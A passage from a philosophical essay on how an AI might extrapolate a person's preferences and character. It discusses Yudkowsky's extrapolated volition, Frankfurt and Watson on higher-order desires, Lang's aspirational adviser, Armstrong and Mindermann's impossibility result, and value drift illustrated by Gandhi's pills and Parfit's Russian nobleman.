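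An AI that acted only on each addict's behaviour would buy drugs for both. Frankfurt's distinction gives it a reason to treat them differently, even though their behaviour and cravings are the same. But the distinction doesn't help when someone has never taken sides among their own desires. Frankfurt thinks adults can be wanton to varying degrees, and presumably most people have never considered whether they want to be as sarcastic or as punctual as they are.

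People can wish to change their traits as well as their desires. A shy man may wish that he wanted company, which is a second-order desire, and also that he didn't blush, which isn't. Both wishes are *meta-preferences*, or preferences about which preferences or traits to have.

### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to a mind that an AI can inspect. Fred, from the example of the two boxes, has decided to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and that somebody has to stop him. The AI finds that Fred simply hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, as his people's myths promise.

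The AI predicts that Fred will eventually stop believing in celestial beings, but that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger anyway. It then models a Fred with less hatred, and this Fred is horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve. (Yudkowsky wouldn't kill Steve for anyone. He is asking whether doing so would count as helping Fred.)

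The modelled Fred's horror does little to show that the AI was right to reduce his hatred. If the AI had reduced his gentleness instead, it might have produced a man who despised his old scruples. Either change produces a Fred who approves of the traits he has left. The reason to reduce the hatred is that the real Fred already rejects it as a ground for killing and hopes to lose it. The prediction about celestial beings supports this by showing that his hope doesn't depend on a false belief.

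Yudkowsky objects to a designer simply telling the AI to extrapolate people's compassion and ignore their hatred, because the designer's preference for compassion is itself a human judgement. He would rather have the AI extrapolate that judgement from the people concerned, by including their wish to be better people. He uses *human* for what people are and *humane* for what they, being human, wish they were. The result therefore depends on whether Fred has that wish. If he were proud of his grudges and found nothing in himself that objected to them, an AI following the rule to extrapolate only the aspects of a personality that its owner wants included would keep his hatred.

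### Which self does the endorsing

That rule looks circular. If the AI asks the present Fred which parts of him to include, his hatred influences the answer. If it asks a Fred without the hatred, it has already decided to leave the hatred out.

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI can't define an improvement by consulting the improved person. People can't learn what "flongy" means by asking how they would define it if they were flongier. But the AI can start with Fred's present idea of wisdom, model a Fred who is wiser in that sense, ask him what wisdom is, and repeat the process. The answers may eventually stop changing. The AI must also track how far each successive Fred is from the real one.

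Let $S$ be a set of traits and desires, and let $E(S)$ be the set that a person with $S$ would want to have. The process starts with the present self, $S_0$, and repeats $S_{n+1}=E(S_n)$. It stops at any $S^*$ for which $E(S^*)=S^*$, because a person with those traits and desires would not want to change them.

For example, let a single number, $w$, represent how many hours a week a lawyer is content to work, and suppose that

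$$w_{n+1}=60-\tfrac{1}{2}w_n$$

The lawyer is at 60 and wishes he were content with 30. The man content with 30 would feel idle and wish he were at 45, the man at 45 would wish he were at 37.5, and the sequence approaches 40. A man at 40 wants to stay as he is. If each version reacted more strongly, so that $w_{n+1}=80-w_n$, the sequence would alternate between 60 and 20 forever. A man at 40 would still want to stay as he is, but the sequence would never reach 40.

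Even when the process settles, the result may not be what the present self asked for. The lawyer wanted to be content with 30, but the AI has modelled someone content with 40.

The extrapolation can also have several steady states. Suppose Fred grew up believing that a man who stops hating his family's enemies has no honour. If the AI starts with his wish to be gentle, it will remove the hatred and then the code of honour that requires it. If it starts with the code of honour, it will treat the wish to be gentle as a weakness and remove it. Each resulting Fred would be content with himself and have a low opinion of the other.

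Yudkowsky expects something similar of the whole procedure, in that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent ones. He can accept this as long as humanity ends up somewhere good. It is harder to accept for one person, because the choice of starting point determines what character that person ends up with.

### Why a higher-order wish should win

Frankfurt's theory has its own regress. If a second-order desire can settle a conflict between first-order desires, a third-order desire could settle a conflict between second-order ones, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that people can end the regress without being arbitrary. A man who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can dismiss the question of whether he wants to have that second-order desire, because his commitment, Frankfurt writes, "resounds" through all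 the higher orders.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, finds this unhelpful because a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it has no special authority when desires conflict. Someone could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. And if calling a commitment decisive just means refusing to consider further questions, the stopping point is arbitrary. According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Peeters thinks Frankfurt's later attempts do end the regress, but still don't adequately explain what makes someone a person.

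Watson would look instead at what a person *values*, meaning the principles and ends that, when calm and not deceiving herself, she would say make for a good and defensible life. People mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and only then want the desire for that action to move them. On this view, Fred's wish to lose his hatred has authority because he judges hatred to be a bad reason for killing, and it would have none if it were merely another urge.

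Watson's account also explains how a higher-order wish can be less truly someone's own than the desire it opposes. He describes people who have absorbed the idea that divorce is wicked and recoil from it, although they see no justification for staying married. A woman in this position might wish that she didn't want to leave. This wish is of a higher order than her desire to leave, but it comes from her upbringing. Her desire to leave agrees with her own judgement. An AI that always favoured higher-order wishes would keep her in the marriage.

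An AI could try to find out what someone values by asking her on many occasions, including when she is rested, tired or fresh from an argument. Watson notes that some desires affect people's judgement only while they last, so a view that appears only in certain moods deserves less trust. But he also admits that few people have a coherent set of values that they could articulate. Some people's considered values are also worse than their impulses. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps the slave Jim to escape, although he sincerely believes this is wrong and feels guilty. If asked when calm, he might have wished to be less soft-hearted, and the rule about including only the parts of a personality that the person wants would then leave out the best thing about him.

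Noggle's idea of central concerns might protect Huck if his friendship with Jim supports enough of the rest of his life. Alternatively, meta-preferences could have a weight instead of a veto, as the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes. A strong attachment could then outweigh a faint wish to be rid of it.

The origin of a wish also matters more than Frankfurt allows. He describes a third addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would restore it if it began to fade. Frankfurt says this man takes the drug of his own free will, and could do so even if someone else had deliberately made him an addict. But an AI that produced the craving could have produced the delight too, just as the scientist could make the new Chloe grateful.

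### Whether she can judge the person she would become

People who wish to change often want something they can't yet appreciate. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025), a philosophical paper on personalised AI advisers, draws on two philosophers whose accounts suggest different answers about whether people can judge the result of such a change in advance.

L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and if it can also change what she cares about. Having a first child is the standard example. Noggle's impatient man can't work out in advance how good fatherhood would be for him, because he doesn't know what it would be like and the preferences he would judge it by now may change. Parents can tell him that they are glad they had children, but parenthood may have changed the preferences they judge by. Even if an AI predicted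 with perfect accuracy that he would be glad, he would be in much the same position, because he would still have to decide whether to become the person who is glad.

Agnes Callard's account of *aspiration* gives the present self a larger role. An aspirant tries to acquire a value that she only partly grasps. For example, a student might take a music course because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons *proleptic*, or anticipatory. In a passage that Lang quotes, such a reason has a "proximate face that speaks to the person she is now", and another face that only the person she becomes will see fully. The student can therefore judge her later self, imperfectly at first and better as she learns, and she can drop the course if her suspicion proves wrong.

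Which account fits may depend on how gradual the change is. Someone taking weekly music lessons can reconsider along the way, but a person becomes a parent all at once. Mara's one-day trial at a small meeting makes the larger decision more like taking lessons.

Callard's account also creates a difficulty for extrapolation that Paul's doesn't. Teachers can encourage an aspirant, but they can't implant a love of music in her, because she has to do part of the work herself. An AI could model the student as she would be after ten years of lessons and learn what she would want then. But the real student hasn't done that work yet. If the AI acted on those preferences now, it might buy her a season of string quartet concerts that would bore her.

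### Serving her as she is or as she hopes to be

An adviser that stays with one person for years faces these difficulties repeatedly, because both the person and her hopes keep changing. Lang calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she began with, but it would then ignore real changes of heart. It can instead "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values and hopes she says she has now, which would mean going along with every excuse.

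Lang imagines an adviser that builds two models of its user from what she tells it and from data about her behaviour. One represents her as she is, and the other her *aspirational self*, the person she hopes to become. Its advice always aims to narrow the gap between them. If she aspires to be a strict vegetarian and a host offers her meat, it will suggest declining.

The aspirational self is an unreliable guide, however. The user's idea of it may be vague, romantic or contradictory, and it is unlikely to stay the same for long. Mara might say she wants to be bold because she would like to interpret at conferences, or because her sister keeps telling her to be. She might imagine a woman who commands a room and also never minds being ignored. Lang adds that people have preferences about how they change. Someone who wants to lose 20 pounds may want to do it by Christmas through diet, not within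 a month by any means.

The hardest moment comes when the user rejects the advice and denies that she holds the value behind it. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- The adviser's models of her were wrong or too coarse.
- She has really changed her mind.
- She still holds the value but is failing to live up to it, and disowns it to excuse herself. This can be a case of *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement.

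For example, a man who wanted to live as a utilitarian, doing whatever produces the most good overall, hears that he should give away far more of his money. He replies that utilitarianism is too demanding. He may have found a good objection to the theory, or he may just want to keep the money.

Lang's answer is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user question each other and both must give reasons. The adviser might ask the would-be utilitarian what he felt when it suggested the donation, whether earlier ideals had also seemed too demanding, and what is different this time. The more abrupt, important and poorly explained a change of values is, the more explanation the adviser requires before it revises its models. He has to show only that the new values are now his, not that they are right. By default the adviser supports the outlook he has endorsed after deliberation, but it stays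 open to the idea that a competing impulse may be the beginning of a better one, as it was for Huck. When the evidence is unclear, it leaves its models unchanged and keeps listening.

This is a version of the acceptance test spread over years, and its merit is that the person helps decide who she becomes. But Lang's proposal is untested, and the signs he wants the adviser to look for are uncertain. He suggests that a feeling of having betrayed one's integrity points to akrasia, while a feeling of estrangement from the old value points to a real change. By that standard, the adviser would suspect akrasia in the woman in Watson's example, who would feel guilty about her divorce although she no longer saw anything wrong with it. Lang grants that such evidence can mislead, and that the proposal needs more work for people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussion. The adviser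 could accept an excuse from an articulate user, or might miss a real change in a sincere user who struggles to explain it.

The adviser can also bring about what it predicts. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, and a user who hears that she is really ambitious may start to behave that way. Lang would have the adviser influence people cautiously by default, and let them choose a more forceful style.

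Lang and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the rules for judging a change should be open to change. Yudkowsky wants his process to be able to rewrite itself entirely if people would want that. Lang points out that if a user could revise her adviser's theory of how values change, the adviser would have to use the old theory to approve the revision, and would then discard the theory that justified its approval. He therefore has the designers set the theory in advance. If they choose a bad one, the adviser could keep treating a user's new convictions as lapses, however often she explained them.

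## Telling a trait of character from an error

An AI that extrapolates a person's preferences has to remove her errors and keep her character, but many traits could be either. An impatient man may care little about the distant future, or he may just fail to picture it. A cautious woman may hate losses more than most people do, or she may overestimate how often they happen. Pessimism is a temperament, but it is also a habit of expecting bad things that mostly don't happen. If the AI mistakes part of a person's character for an error, for example by treating a sincere new conviction as a lapse, it ends up with wishes that aren't hers. If it leaves a real error in place, it acts on her mistake.

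### A woman who declines every party

Ines has declined all 40 invitations she received in two years. She may prefer solitude, she may want to go but be too shy to say yes, or she may wrongly expect to be bored.

| Explanation | What a party would be worth to her | What she expects it to be worth | Could she bring herself to go? | What she would want after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers solitude | 3 | 3 | Yes | To stay at home |
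| Shyness stops her | 8 | 8 | No | To go |
| She misjudges parties | 8 | 3 | Yes | To go |

In the notation used earlier for Mara's choice, solitude is part of Ines's preferences $u_\theta$, shyness affects the actions open to her $C_\theta$, and misjudgement affects her expectations $p_\theta$. The shy Ines and the mistaken one end up with the same wish, but the AI has to change the shy one much more, because it has to correct more than a single belief. It has to remove a trait that probably also affects how she talks to colleagues, shopkeepers and strangers on trains.

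The table also oversimplifies shyness by treating it only as an obstacle. Dread is unpleasant in itself. If an evening of it lowers the party's value to her from 8 to 4, staying at home is the better choice. So what the extrapolated Ines wants depends on whether the AI counts dread as something she cares about avoiding or as an obstacle to what she cares about. Her record contains the same 40 refusals in all of these cases.

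### Why behaviour can't decide

Watching Ines for longer wouldn't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They start with an environment, which consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a starting state and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. A *reward function* $R$ gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, and represents what a person wants. A *policy* $\pi$ specifies which action she takes in each state, and represents her behaviour. A *planner* $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all her rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her actual policy, $\dot\pi$, if together they produce it:

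$$p(R)=\dot{\pi}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows Ines's policy $\dot\pi$ perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. Even then, every reward function is compatible with her policy under some planner, because one possible planner outputs that policy whatever the reward is. Her behavior therefore can't rule out that she longs to be a trapeze artist but is extremely bad at pursuing it.

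A wrong guess can be expensive. The *regret* of a policy, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)$, is how much less reward it collects than the best possible policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, according to which, for any policy $\pi$ that the AI might follow,

$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

So whatever the AI does for Ines, some reward function compatible with everything she has ever done gives it a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

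Scientists often face data that many theories fit, and they prefer the simplest. The main result of the paper is that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that generates them. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be:

- $(p_{\dot\pi},\,0)$: Ines wants nothing, and her planner outputs her actual behaviour regardless of the reward.
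- $(p_g,\,R_{\dot\pi})$: Whatever Ines actually does has a reward of 1 and anything else has 0. Her planner is *greedy*, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- $(-p_g,\,-R_{\dot\pi})$: Whatever Ines actually does has a reward of −1 and anything else has 0. Her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If the AI adopted the pair with no reward, it would find no wishes of Ines's to extrapolate. The greedy pair would treat every habit as a preference, which would imply that Ines wanted to lose her keys on Tuesday and has no errors to correct. The reversed pair would imply that she has always done the opposite of what she wanted.

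These pairs are simple because each one is her policy plus a few lines of code. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function yields it. A sensible pair probably needs more code, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. A standard way of favouring simpler hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the sensible pair is only 20 bits longer than an absurd one, the AI will initially consider it about a million times less likely, and no observation of her behaviour will change that ratio. Simplicity can't even distinguish her wishes from their opposites. If $(p,R)$ is the right pair, then $(-p,-R)$, which reverses both her wishes and the way she pursues them, fits equally well and is about as simple.

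The result is limited because it depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character, though they would have to know the right pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible pairs are more complex. They argue this partly from people's disagreement about what is irrational. People whom Slovic and Tversky asked about a famous puzzle involving gambles gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a division of Ines's behaviour into wishes and errors also contains information about whoever made it, including their personality. For example, an outgoing observer may think she is shy when a solitary one would think she is contented.

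Talking to Ines doesn't avoid the problem of telling a trait from an error, because what she says is behaviour too. Suppose the AI tells her that she would enjoy parties, and she starts going. It may have corrected her forecast of what she would enjoy, or it may have made her want to please it. To tell which, the AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, such as the assumption that accurate information changes people's beliefs but not their wishes. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

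### What happens when introverts act extraverted

Some evidence suggests that introverts as a group resemble the mistaken Ines. In several studies, researchers at Carleton University found some support for the idea that introverts underestimate how much they will enjoy acting extraverted, particularly when they are explicitly told to do so. The researchers suggest that persuading an introvert to enter a sociable situation might be easier than asking her to change how she behaves. If Ines is like these introverts, she needs a more accurate idea of how much she would enjoy the evening, not a different temperament.

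However, a forecast about one evening is different from a forecast about a way of life. *Costs and benefits of acting extraverted* (Jacques-Hamilton, Sun and Smillie, 2019) reports a randomised controlled trial of 147 people, some of whom tried to act extraverted in their daily lives for a week. Acting extraverted improved well-being on average, but it left introverts with more negative feelings and made them feel more tired and less authentic.

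Margolis and Lyubomirsky (2020) tested a longer period. According to UC Riverside's *Research suggests happiest introverts may be extraverts* (2019), 123 participants spent one week acting like extraverts and another acting like introverts, and extraverted behaviour improved their well-being. Scientific American reports that Margolis and Lyubomirsky looked for the pattern of introverts suffering and didn't find it. The study designs may explain some of the difference. If a week of deliberate withdrawal makes people miserable, the extraverted week will look good by comparison, even for someone who would have been happiest behaving as usual.

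The drawbacks in the earlier trial may also have come from the instructions. In *“Act more like an extravert” intervention has “wholly positive” benefits for many*, Jarrett points out that everyone got the same instructions, with little guidance on how to follow them. The researchers thought that a milder programme that left people freer to retreat to an introverted "restorative niche" might have fewer drawbacks. So an introvert who felt worse after seven days of acting extraverted might still have liked one party.

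Even tiredness is weaker evidence of character than people tend to think. PsyPost describes research by Leikas in which sociable behaviour reduced fatigue at first but increased it about three hours later, equally for introverts and extraverts. If Ines comes home drained and concludes that she isn't a party person, she is mistaking something that happens to most people for a trait of her own. She is still right to expect the tiredness, and she may reasonably care about it.

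Feeling authentic is harder to interpret. *Why is authenticity associated with being and acting extraverted*, by Wilt, Sun and colleagues, reports four studies (with 205, 97, 147 and 129 participants) of whether positive feelings explain why people feel more authentic when they are or act extraverted. In an article about this research, they write that introverts who act extraverted may feel better and potentially more like themselves, at least in the short term. That seems to contradict the trial, but an introvert may well feel like herself in a lively moment she chose and false when asked to be lively for a week. If good moods do make people feel authentic, then a person's sense that "this is the real me" is poor evidence of her character, because it may only mean that she is in a good mood. Participants in the studies by Newman and colleagues similarly tended to see a person's true self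 in whatever they considered good.

An AI can't tell from any of this which row of the table Ines belongs in. Even if introverts on average underestimate how much they will enjoy parties, Ines might predict her own enjoyment accurately. She might also enjoy every party she went to and still prefer to stay at home, because she is writing a book and enjoyment isn't all she wants.

### Whether a rational person is hiding inside

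Economists face a similar problem when people's choices conflict. In one experiment, students who were given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while others choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we still don't know which price is a student's real valuation. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a common response they call *preference purification*. Economists who use it treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly.

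Infante and colleagues argue that purifying preferences assumes an *inner rational agent* inside each person, who reasons without error, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Nobody has explained the psychology of this agent. The picture is also a problem for extrapolation because it places temperament in the shell. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, lists flaws that include overconfidence, exaggerated optimism, inertia, inattention, myopia and conformity. Many of these could also be traits of a well-loved relative, and removing them all would leave little of that person's character.

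Infante and colleagues discuss a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for choosing an unconscious patient's treatment based on her earlier answers to survey questions. The method estimates how she distorts probabilities and how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains, then removes both effects. Suppose she weighs losses twice as heavily, and an operation has even odds of giving her ten more good years or costing her six. By her own weighting, the operation is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so she would refuse it. Without the extra weight, it is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so the physician operates. This corrects a mistake if her caution was an error, but if it was part of her character, the physician has acted on the preferences of a braver person.

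Infante and colleagues also question whether perfect reasoning would produce consistent preferences. In their example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake or fruit is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but is otherwise just like Joe. SuperReasoner is in effect Joe's extrapolated self. He knows exactly how the cake will taste and what it will do to his health, but those facts may not determine which option is better, and he still feels drawn to the more prominent one. Taking it violates no principle of sound reasoning. If someone insists that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner can invent one, but it won't be a ranking that Joe already had.

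They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. A household that pays more for exactly the same energy has made one, because prices rank the options objectively. They also accept that a physician may need to tidy up a patient's answers to reach any decision. They call this *regularisation* and object only to the claim that the tidied preferences were the patient's all along. An AI could avoid that claim by saying that it had constructed a workable version of Ines's wishes rather than discovered them.

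Defenders of this field, known as behavioural welfare economics, have replied in several ways. Sugden, in a later response to critics, paraphrases Cass Sunstein as answering that people's errors are too obvious and too important for us to wait for a definition of error. That may be enough for energy bills, but it doesn't help with Ines, whose error is far from obvious. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues argue that Hausman's reply also relies on an inner rational agent.

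Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, offers a more careful defence. He agrees that many definitions of a mistake are circular, since economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistaken. He instead separates *direct judgements*, about things a person cares about for their own sake, from *indirect judgements*, about what will lead to those things. Fred wanted the diamond but asked for the wrong box, so only his indirect judgement was mistaken. Bernheim's own example is a similar mix-up over boxes of fruit. He would correct only indirect judgements, and if the person's remaining choices still conflict, he doesn't try to resolve the conflict. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put, then having it makes them better off by at least $3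 and at most $5.

Bernheim's approach can sometimes distinguish impatience from error. In an experiment that Sugden describes, he and his co-researchers offered people the same investment in two forms. For example, $100 might grow at 7% a year for ten years, or the investment might be described as paying $197 at the end. An impatient woman will put a low value on both, but a woman who doesn't understand compound interest may undervalue only the version with the percentage. Bernheim would then trust her valuation of the other. Sugden objects that ordinary people don't first calculate a payment and then discount it for the delay, so there may be no faulty step in their thinking to correct. But if the woman learns that her money would nearly double and says she had no idea, the AI has good reason to call her low valuation an error, however she reached it.

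Sugden's other objection is more serious for extrapolation. He thinks what matters to people may depend on the moment as much as their choices do, so direct judgements may be no more stable than indirect ones. Thoma (2020) defends Bernheim's approach against him. According to Sugden, she defines a person's latent preferences as those the person would reach by well-informed reasoning from their current interests, without changing the fundamental ones. This is close to Noggle's rule about central concerns, and it also requires the AI to know which interests are fundamental. If Ines cares most about solitude on Mondays and about friendship on Fridays, good reasoning from her current interests will give a different result each time.

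### Facts, endorsement and what she pictures

Brandt's test would keep the desires that survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the facts. It works well for Ines's mistake, since her reluctance would disappear once she knew what parties are like, but it works badly for fears. A man may know perfectly well that the spiders in his cellar are harmless and still refuse to go down there, so the test would count his phobia as part of what he wants. The test can also remove too much. Someone who cheerfully starts one business after another might lose heart if he had to keep looking at the failure rates, and his friends would say he had lost the best thing about him.

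An AI could instead ask people which of their traits they want to keep. The shy Ines would choose to lose her shyness, the solitary Ines would keep her love of solitude, and the businessman might rather be hopeful than accurate. But the mistaken Ines would also approve of her evenings at home, because she thinks parties are dull. Endorsement is little help until the person knows the relevant facts, and even then it leads to the regress described earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

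Evidence about what people think could separate people who behave identically. Armstrong has since proposed looking for preferences in the comparisons people make within their mental models. When an invitation arrives, the solitary Ines might picture the book she would have to put down, the shy Ines might picture faces turning towards her as she walks in, and the mistaken Ines might picture two hours of talk about kitchens. But the AI would still need a rule for which thoughts express wishes, since picturing the faces could mean that Ines wants to avoid them or that they keep her from friends she wants to see. What people picture also depends on their state. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers chose snacks for the following week, and more of them chose unhealthy ones if asked in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier.

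The three kinds of evidence probably work best together. What Ines imagines can suggest which explanation to check, facts can correct her forecast, and she can decide about whatever the facts don't change. Her opinion of her own shyness will be better informed once she has been to a party or two. Until then, an AI could follow Bernheim and leave the conflict unresolved, neither accepting invitations for her nor telling her friends to stop sending them. Declining each invitation takes her a minute if she really prefers solitude, and she can still accept the next one if she is shy or mistaken.

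## How small changes add up to a different person

Correcting one forecast about parties would change Ines very little. But an AI that extrapolates someone over decades makes many corrections, each to the person the earlier ones produced. These corrections can lead to *drift*, a large change of character that builds up through steps that each seem acceptable.

### Strong links and distant ends

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two relations that help to describe drift. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links between an earlier and a later self. For example, the later self remembers something the earlier one did, carries out an intention she formed, or still has one of her beliefs, desires or traits. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong if there are at least half as many links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. *Psychological continuity*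 consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit thought connectedness was the more important of the two.

Monday's self can be strongly connected to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's to Wednesday's, without Monday's being strongly connected to Wednesday's. Monday's self is still continuous with Wednesday's, because continuity is defined as an overlapping chain of strong connections.

Suppose each step of an extrapolation keeps 98% of the features the last self had, that the losses fall at random, and that nothing lost comes back. Then

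$$0.98^{34}\approx 0.50\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$$

Each self is almost identical to the one before it, so the self at step 100 is continuous with the original. But from step 35 onwards, each self has less than half of the original's features, and the self at step 100 has about 13% of them.

If each step removed a random 2% of a woman's remaining features, she would keep about 13% of them after 100 steps. Real losses probably aren't random. If a fifth of her features were central and never changed, and the rest disappeared at the same rate, she would keep about 31%. The percentages also don't show exactly which features survive. In the random case, the 13% might include her love for her sister, or only minor features such as how she takes her tea and a dislike of wool.

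### Limiting each step or the whole distance

An AI's designers could try to prevent drift by limiting the size of each step. Suppose no step may exceed 0.05, using the distance between trait profiles defined earlier. A hundred steps in the same direction could still carry Mara a distance of 5, while two random strangers are typically about 3.2 apart. If the steps went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and she would typically end up about 0.5 from where she began. A step limit therefore works fairly well against random fluctuation but poorly against steady change in one direction. Extrapolation usually produces steady change, since it is meant to make people wiser, better informed or more like the people they wish to be.

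The designers could instead limit the total distance from the present self. With a limit of 1.5, the same steady push would have to stop after 30 steps, and dividing it into smaller steps wouldn't get it any further. Yudkowsky measures distance by how hard a wish would be to explain to the present self, so his measure doesn't reset at every step either.

The drawback of a total limit, as before, is that it rejects much of the change in an ordinary life. A step limit lets each change through once someone has examined it. Examining changes one at a time catches errors well but is poor at revealing that they all point the same way.

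The acceptance test can go wrong in the same way if it checks only whether each self would accept the next one. Every step could pass, even though the present self would reject the final one.

### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* has a clear example of such a chain. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But he accepts a million dollars to take a different pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving some lives.

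Gandhi might sensibly decide to take five pills and stop at 95%. But the Gandhi at 95% decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism. Suppose every Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself five points lower and no further. The original wants to stop at 95, the Gandhi at 95 wants to stop at 90, and so on. None of them makes a mistake by his own standards, yet after a hundred pills Gandhi has $100 million and no reluctance to kill.

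Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit of five pills before he takes any. He could swear an oath, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a *Schelling fence*, after the *Schelling point*, which here means an arbitrary point that gains special value as a dividing line. Nothing makes 95 more special than 94, but a limit that Gandhi can't renegotiate lets him collect $5 million safely. If he can't bind himself, he should probably treat the first pill as the start of the whole series and refuse it.

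Gandhi has to commit to the fence at 95 before he takes any pills, because once he reaches 95 he would rather set it at 90. An AI that extrapolates someone can keep to a fence more easily, because the modelled selves can't take another step unless the AI computes it, and the AI can store the fence where they can't change it. It can also compare the result with the real person, who hasn't changed. But Gandhi knows exactly how much each pill takes from him, and there is no such measure for Mara's character. If the AI misjudges how far the modelled selves have moved from her, it could pass the fence without noticing.

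### The young Russian and his wife

Fixing a limit in advance gives the present self power over the later one. This seems obviously right for Gandhi, but less so in Parfit's *Nineteenth-Century Russian*. A young nobleman will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise that she never will, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man begging her as a corrupted later self and not as him.

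In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought the man's wife could reasonably believe that she had made her promise to the young man, and that the older one couldn't release her from it.

Gandhi's pills change him without giving him any reason to change. A landowner may grow more selfish over twenty years, but he also learns things. He might have learned that the peasants would have to sell the land at once to pay their debts, and that a speculator is waiting to buy it. The young man wanted to help the peasants, so by his standards his wife should listen to this. If the older man says only that he has grown fond of the house, he has told her nothing that the young man didn't foresee. The best promise would probably have let new facts change the plan, but not new tastes. But the older man has a motive to present his tastes as facts, and his wife would have to tell them apart using the same kind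 of uncertain evidence that an AI has about Ines.

### When each step has a reason

*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) describes a chain of selves who change because of their own ideals. The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic. His successors come to value all humans equally, then extend their concern to all sentient creatures and then to all living things, because the boundaries between these groups seem arbitrary. Eventually they care about objects as well. The seventh Armstrong would end all life because living things destroy other things.

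Armstrong claims only that this could happen, and that other paths might end in complete indifference. He wants his initial values to prevail whenever they conflict greatly with the extrapolated ones. He isn't impressed that the seventh Armstrong's values grew out of his own, because torture could probably make him accept any values at all. He imagines an opponent objecting that this case is different because he would choose this path. Armstrong replies that now he knows where it leads, he had better choose a different one.

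Some of the steps in Armstrong's chain rely on poor reasoning. A person can care about beetles and still care more about people, and a more intelligent Armstrong would presumably notice this. That makes his chain less plausible, but Gandhi's chain contains no bad reasoning and still ends in disaster.

Readers of the post raised a harder problem, which is that people can be horrified by changes in themselves or their society that most adults today would call good. Children who learned that they would one day care more about work than play might call it a catastrophe. A white man in the eighteenth century might have opposed rights for black people partly because he foresaw that women would ask for rights next. Such horror is decent evidence that the extrapolated self is very different from the present one, but weak evidence that anything went wrong in the changes between them.

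Still, Armstrong's rule has a practical advantage. To forbid the bad step, a designer would have to identify where the chain first goes wrong, which is hard. Rejecting the result only requires looking at the last self. The drawback is that the man from the eighteenth century keeps his prejudice. Another safeguard is to ask only hypotheticals about a single change to the present self, so that there is no chain to drift along.

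### The same arguments in a different order

Even with an agreed limit on distance, an extrapolation can end in several places within it. Let a number between 0 and 1 describe someone's outlook, for example how far she favours an adventurous life over a settled one. She starts at 0.5 and will hear two arguments:

- Argument A moves her to 0.8, provided she is at 0.4 or above when she hears it.
- Argument B moves her to 0.2, provided she is at 0.6 or below.

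If she hears A first, she moves to 0.8, where B no longer affects her. If she hears B first, she moves to 0.2, where A no longer affects her. Both versions of her have heard the same arguments, and hearing them again would change neither. Railton hoped that the order of small changes wouldn't matter in the end, but in this model it determines where she ends up.

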